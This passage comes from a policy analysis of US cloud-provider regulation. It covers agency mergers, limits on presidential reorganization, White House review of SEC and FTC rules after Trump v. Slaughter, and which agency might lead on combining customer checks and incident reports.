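Reformers have to weigh these considerations issue by issue. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, describes the basic choice as whether to lump decisions in one agency or split them among several. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warn against confusing overlap with a lack of coordination. For example, a Form 8-K and a confidential report to CISA overlap very little, but the SEC and CISA still need to coordinate the timing.

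### What happens when agencies merge

Merging agencies doesn't make them agree. In the largest recent merger, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined all or part of 22 federal departments and agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug cases continued after the merger. GAO warned that the arrangements could lead to duplicate investigations and endanger officers.

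Agencies in the same department can still define the same term differently. CISA and the Coast Guard both belong to Homeland Security, yet the Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's proposed definition of a cyber incident. In the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to read "infrastructure as a service" more broadly than NIST does. A new cloud agency could likewise end up with separate offices for security, incidents and customers, each with its own form.

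A merger would still help in one way, because a single official could order those offices to use the same form. Today, nobody below the president can give orders to both CISA and the SEC.

### What a president can reassign

By law, most powers over cloud providers belong to particular agencies. An executive order can tell agencies to consult each other, share drafts or work towards a common definition, where the law allows, but it can't transfer a power that Congress has given to a specific agency.

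| Power | Where the law places it | Could a president move it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying cloud services for government use | General Services Administration | No, while the 2022 FedRAMP law lasts |
| Collecting incident reports under CIRCIA | CISA | No |
| Requiring disclosure to investors | SEC | No |
| Acting against unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | No |
| Examining services performed for banks | Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC | No |
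| Verifying foreign cloud customers | The president, who assigned it to Commerce | Probably |

Customer verification is the exception because it rests on the president's emergency powers. Order 13984 gave the task to Commerce, so another order could presumably give it to Treasury. A later president could move it back as easily, which might make a provider reluctant to rebuild its systems around one department's form.

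Presidents have sometimes reorganized agencies themselves, within limits. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 through an internal reorganization, but Congress defined its legal powers. A 1983 Supreme Court decision later forced Congress to give up the veto it had kept over reorganization plans. Since then, Congress has granted presidents this authority only on the condition that it approves each plan in a fast-track vote. Barack Obama asked for this kind of authority in 2012. No such plan has covered cloud regulation.

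Congress could instead strengthen the coordinator. The Senate harmonization bill would make agencies consult a committee but let them ignore its advice. Freeman and Rossi list stronger tools, including requiring an agency to respond publicly to another agency's views or to obtain its agreement. Even a duty to consult can constrain agencies. The Endangered Species Act makes federal agencies consult wildlife officials before major actions, and this duty can work as a veto in practice because an agency that disregards their advice risks losing in court.

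Stronger coordination also has drawbacks. Shah (2019) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination required by Congress can blur who is accountable and insulate agencies from the president. If a committee forced the SEC and CISA to compromise on a deadline that later failed, each could blame the other.

### White House control of the SEC and the FTC

The SEC and the FTC used to be considerably more independent of the president than CISA or Commerce, but two developments since 2025 have given the White House much more influence over both commissions.

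President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), on 18 February 2025. It requires independent agencies to send significant proposed and final rules to the White House's regulatory review office before publishing them. It also makes the legal views of the president and the Attorney General binding on the agencies' staff, including in court cases. Guidance described by Insurance Journal (2025) bars commissions from publicly discussing proposed rules until the White House has approved them.

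The order covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy. It also states that it doesn't impair any authority the law grants an agency or its head, so the White House can hold up an SEC rule but doesn't acquire the SEC's power to issue one.

The SEC has been following the new procedure. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) reported in August that the agency had submitted three drafts, including its proposal on disclosing executive pay. The SEC published that proposal about three months later, on 13 November. A government list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, shows that on 20 November the White House also received a joint FTC and Justice Department policy statement on certain corporate deals.

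The other development is that the president can now fire FTC commissioners without cause. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of the reasons the FTC's statute required. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statute's limits on removal were unconstitutional. The six justices in the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies on the government's behalf. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the removal limits.

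The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent named the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Federal Reserve governors kept their removal protection under *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day.

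### Could the White House now align their rules?

A president can now press the SEC and the FTC to align their rules with CISA's without naming a lead agency. The White House office that is reviewing the CIRCIA rule would also review any change to Item 1.05, the SEC's four-day disclosure requirement. The office could refuse to clear that change until the two rules used compatible terms. The president could also replace FTC commissioners who wouldn't cooperate, and probably SEC commissioners too.

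A president can't use this influence to merge the rules. The SEC would still have to propose any change, take comments and give reasons that a court could uphold. A president also can't change the 72-hour deadline that Congress set in CIRCIA, or let the SEC protect customers in place of the FTC. White House pressure might reduce the number of definitions that apply to the provider in the table, but the SEC's disclosure requirement and the FTC's security standard would remain.

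Reviewing rules also affects the FTC less than the SEC, because the FTC mostly regulates cloud security through individual cases such as GoDaddy's, and the order doesn't normally require review of a settlement with one company. The president's power to fire commissioners and settle legal interpretations matters more to the FTC's work on cloud security.

Tighter White House control could weaken the protection that Landau described. If the same White House sets priorities for both the SEC and the FTC, a decision to go easy on misleading security claims could stop both agencies from acting. In 2025, the SEC withdrew from the SolarWinds case while the FTC completed the GoDaddy order, which shows that the two can still act differently. But these are only two cases, and both came before the Supreme Court's ruling.

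### Who wrote the November 2026 chip rule?

The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips is a recent example of one department issuing a rule that others wrote. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said on 15 November that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy.

Two days before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized Commerce for not restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms had used Nvidia chips. He said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had all wanted for months to add Megaspeed to an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). After the rule came out, he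 defended the new policy and said that "the remote access has been curtailed" (PBS News, 2026, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

The episode shows that the department with legal authority doesn't always decide the policy. Bessent could complain that Commerce controlled the drafting, but Treasury couldn't put the rule into effect. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the rule is otherwise ordinary for BIS, which filed it, runs the export regulations it amends, and receives companies' comments. A provider worried about the rule therefore has to deal with Commerce, even if the officials who can explain how it was drafted are at Treasury.

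The rule doesn't establish that Treasury now leads on cloud customers. The announcement doesn't specify which department wrote which part, and Commerce may have had political reasons to distance itself from the rule. Treasury also gained no power to grant licences under it. One rule, written during a dispute between two cabinet secretaries, is weak evidence of how the departments will divide the work next time.

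Treasury's involvement didn't harmonize the ownership tests either. The chip rule uses the headquarters test from Commerce's earlier chip controls, not the 50% ownership test from Treasury's sanctions, so a provider with data centres abroad still has to apply both tests. A lead agency would need instructions to combine existing rules, because putting it in charge of drafting a new one isn't enough.

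### What Commerce, CISA and Treasury could each combine

The choice of lead agency depends on which duties the government wants to combine. Each of the three main candidates already runs part of the system:

| Lead agency | What it could combine | What would stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Customer verification and the ownership checks under the chip rule | Sanctions checks; the Justice Department's data rule; all incident reports |
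| CISA | Incident reports to CISA, FedRAMP and federal customers | All customer checks; notices to banks; disclosure to investors |
| Treasury | Sanctions checks and customer verification, if the president moved verification there | Checks under the chip rule; the Justice Department's data rule; all incident reports |

No lead agency would gain much from combining customer checks with incident reports, because the two contain different facts. Choosing Treasury wouldn't put bank supervision under the same agency, because the three bank regulators work independently of Treasury.

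Commerce and Treasury could each combine two of the four ownership checks, but Treasury's pair would affect more providers. Every American provider must obey the sanctions rules, while the chip rule mainly concerns operators with advanced chips abroad. Treasury could design one customer record for both checks and collect it once. It could also use one ownership threshold for both, though raising the verification threshold from 25% to 50% would identify fewer owners.

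Making CISA the lead agency would reduce the work of reporting incidents. A provider checks customers every day but may go years without a reportable attack, so combining incident reports would save few hours in an ordinary year. Most of the benefit would come in the first days of an attack, when the provider's security staff are busiest.

The choice of lead agency would affect the hypothetical thirty-employee company that rents AI chips to start-ups. If it kept its chips in the United States and the government revived customer verification, it would answer to one department about its customers' identities if Treasury led and to two if Commerce did. Choosing CISA wouldn't change its customer checks, and the company might never have an incident to report.
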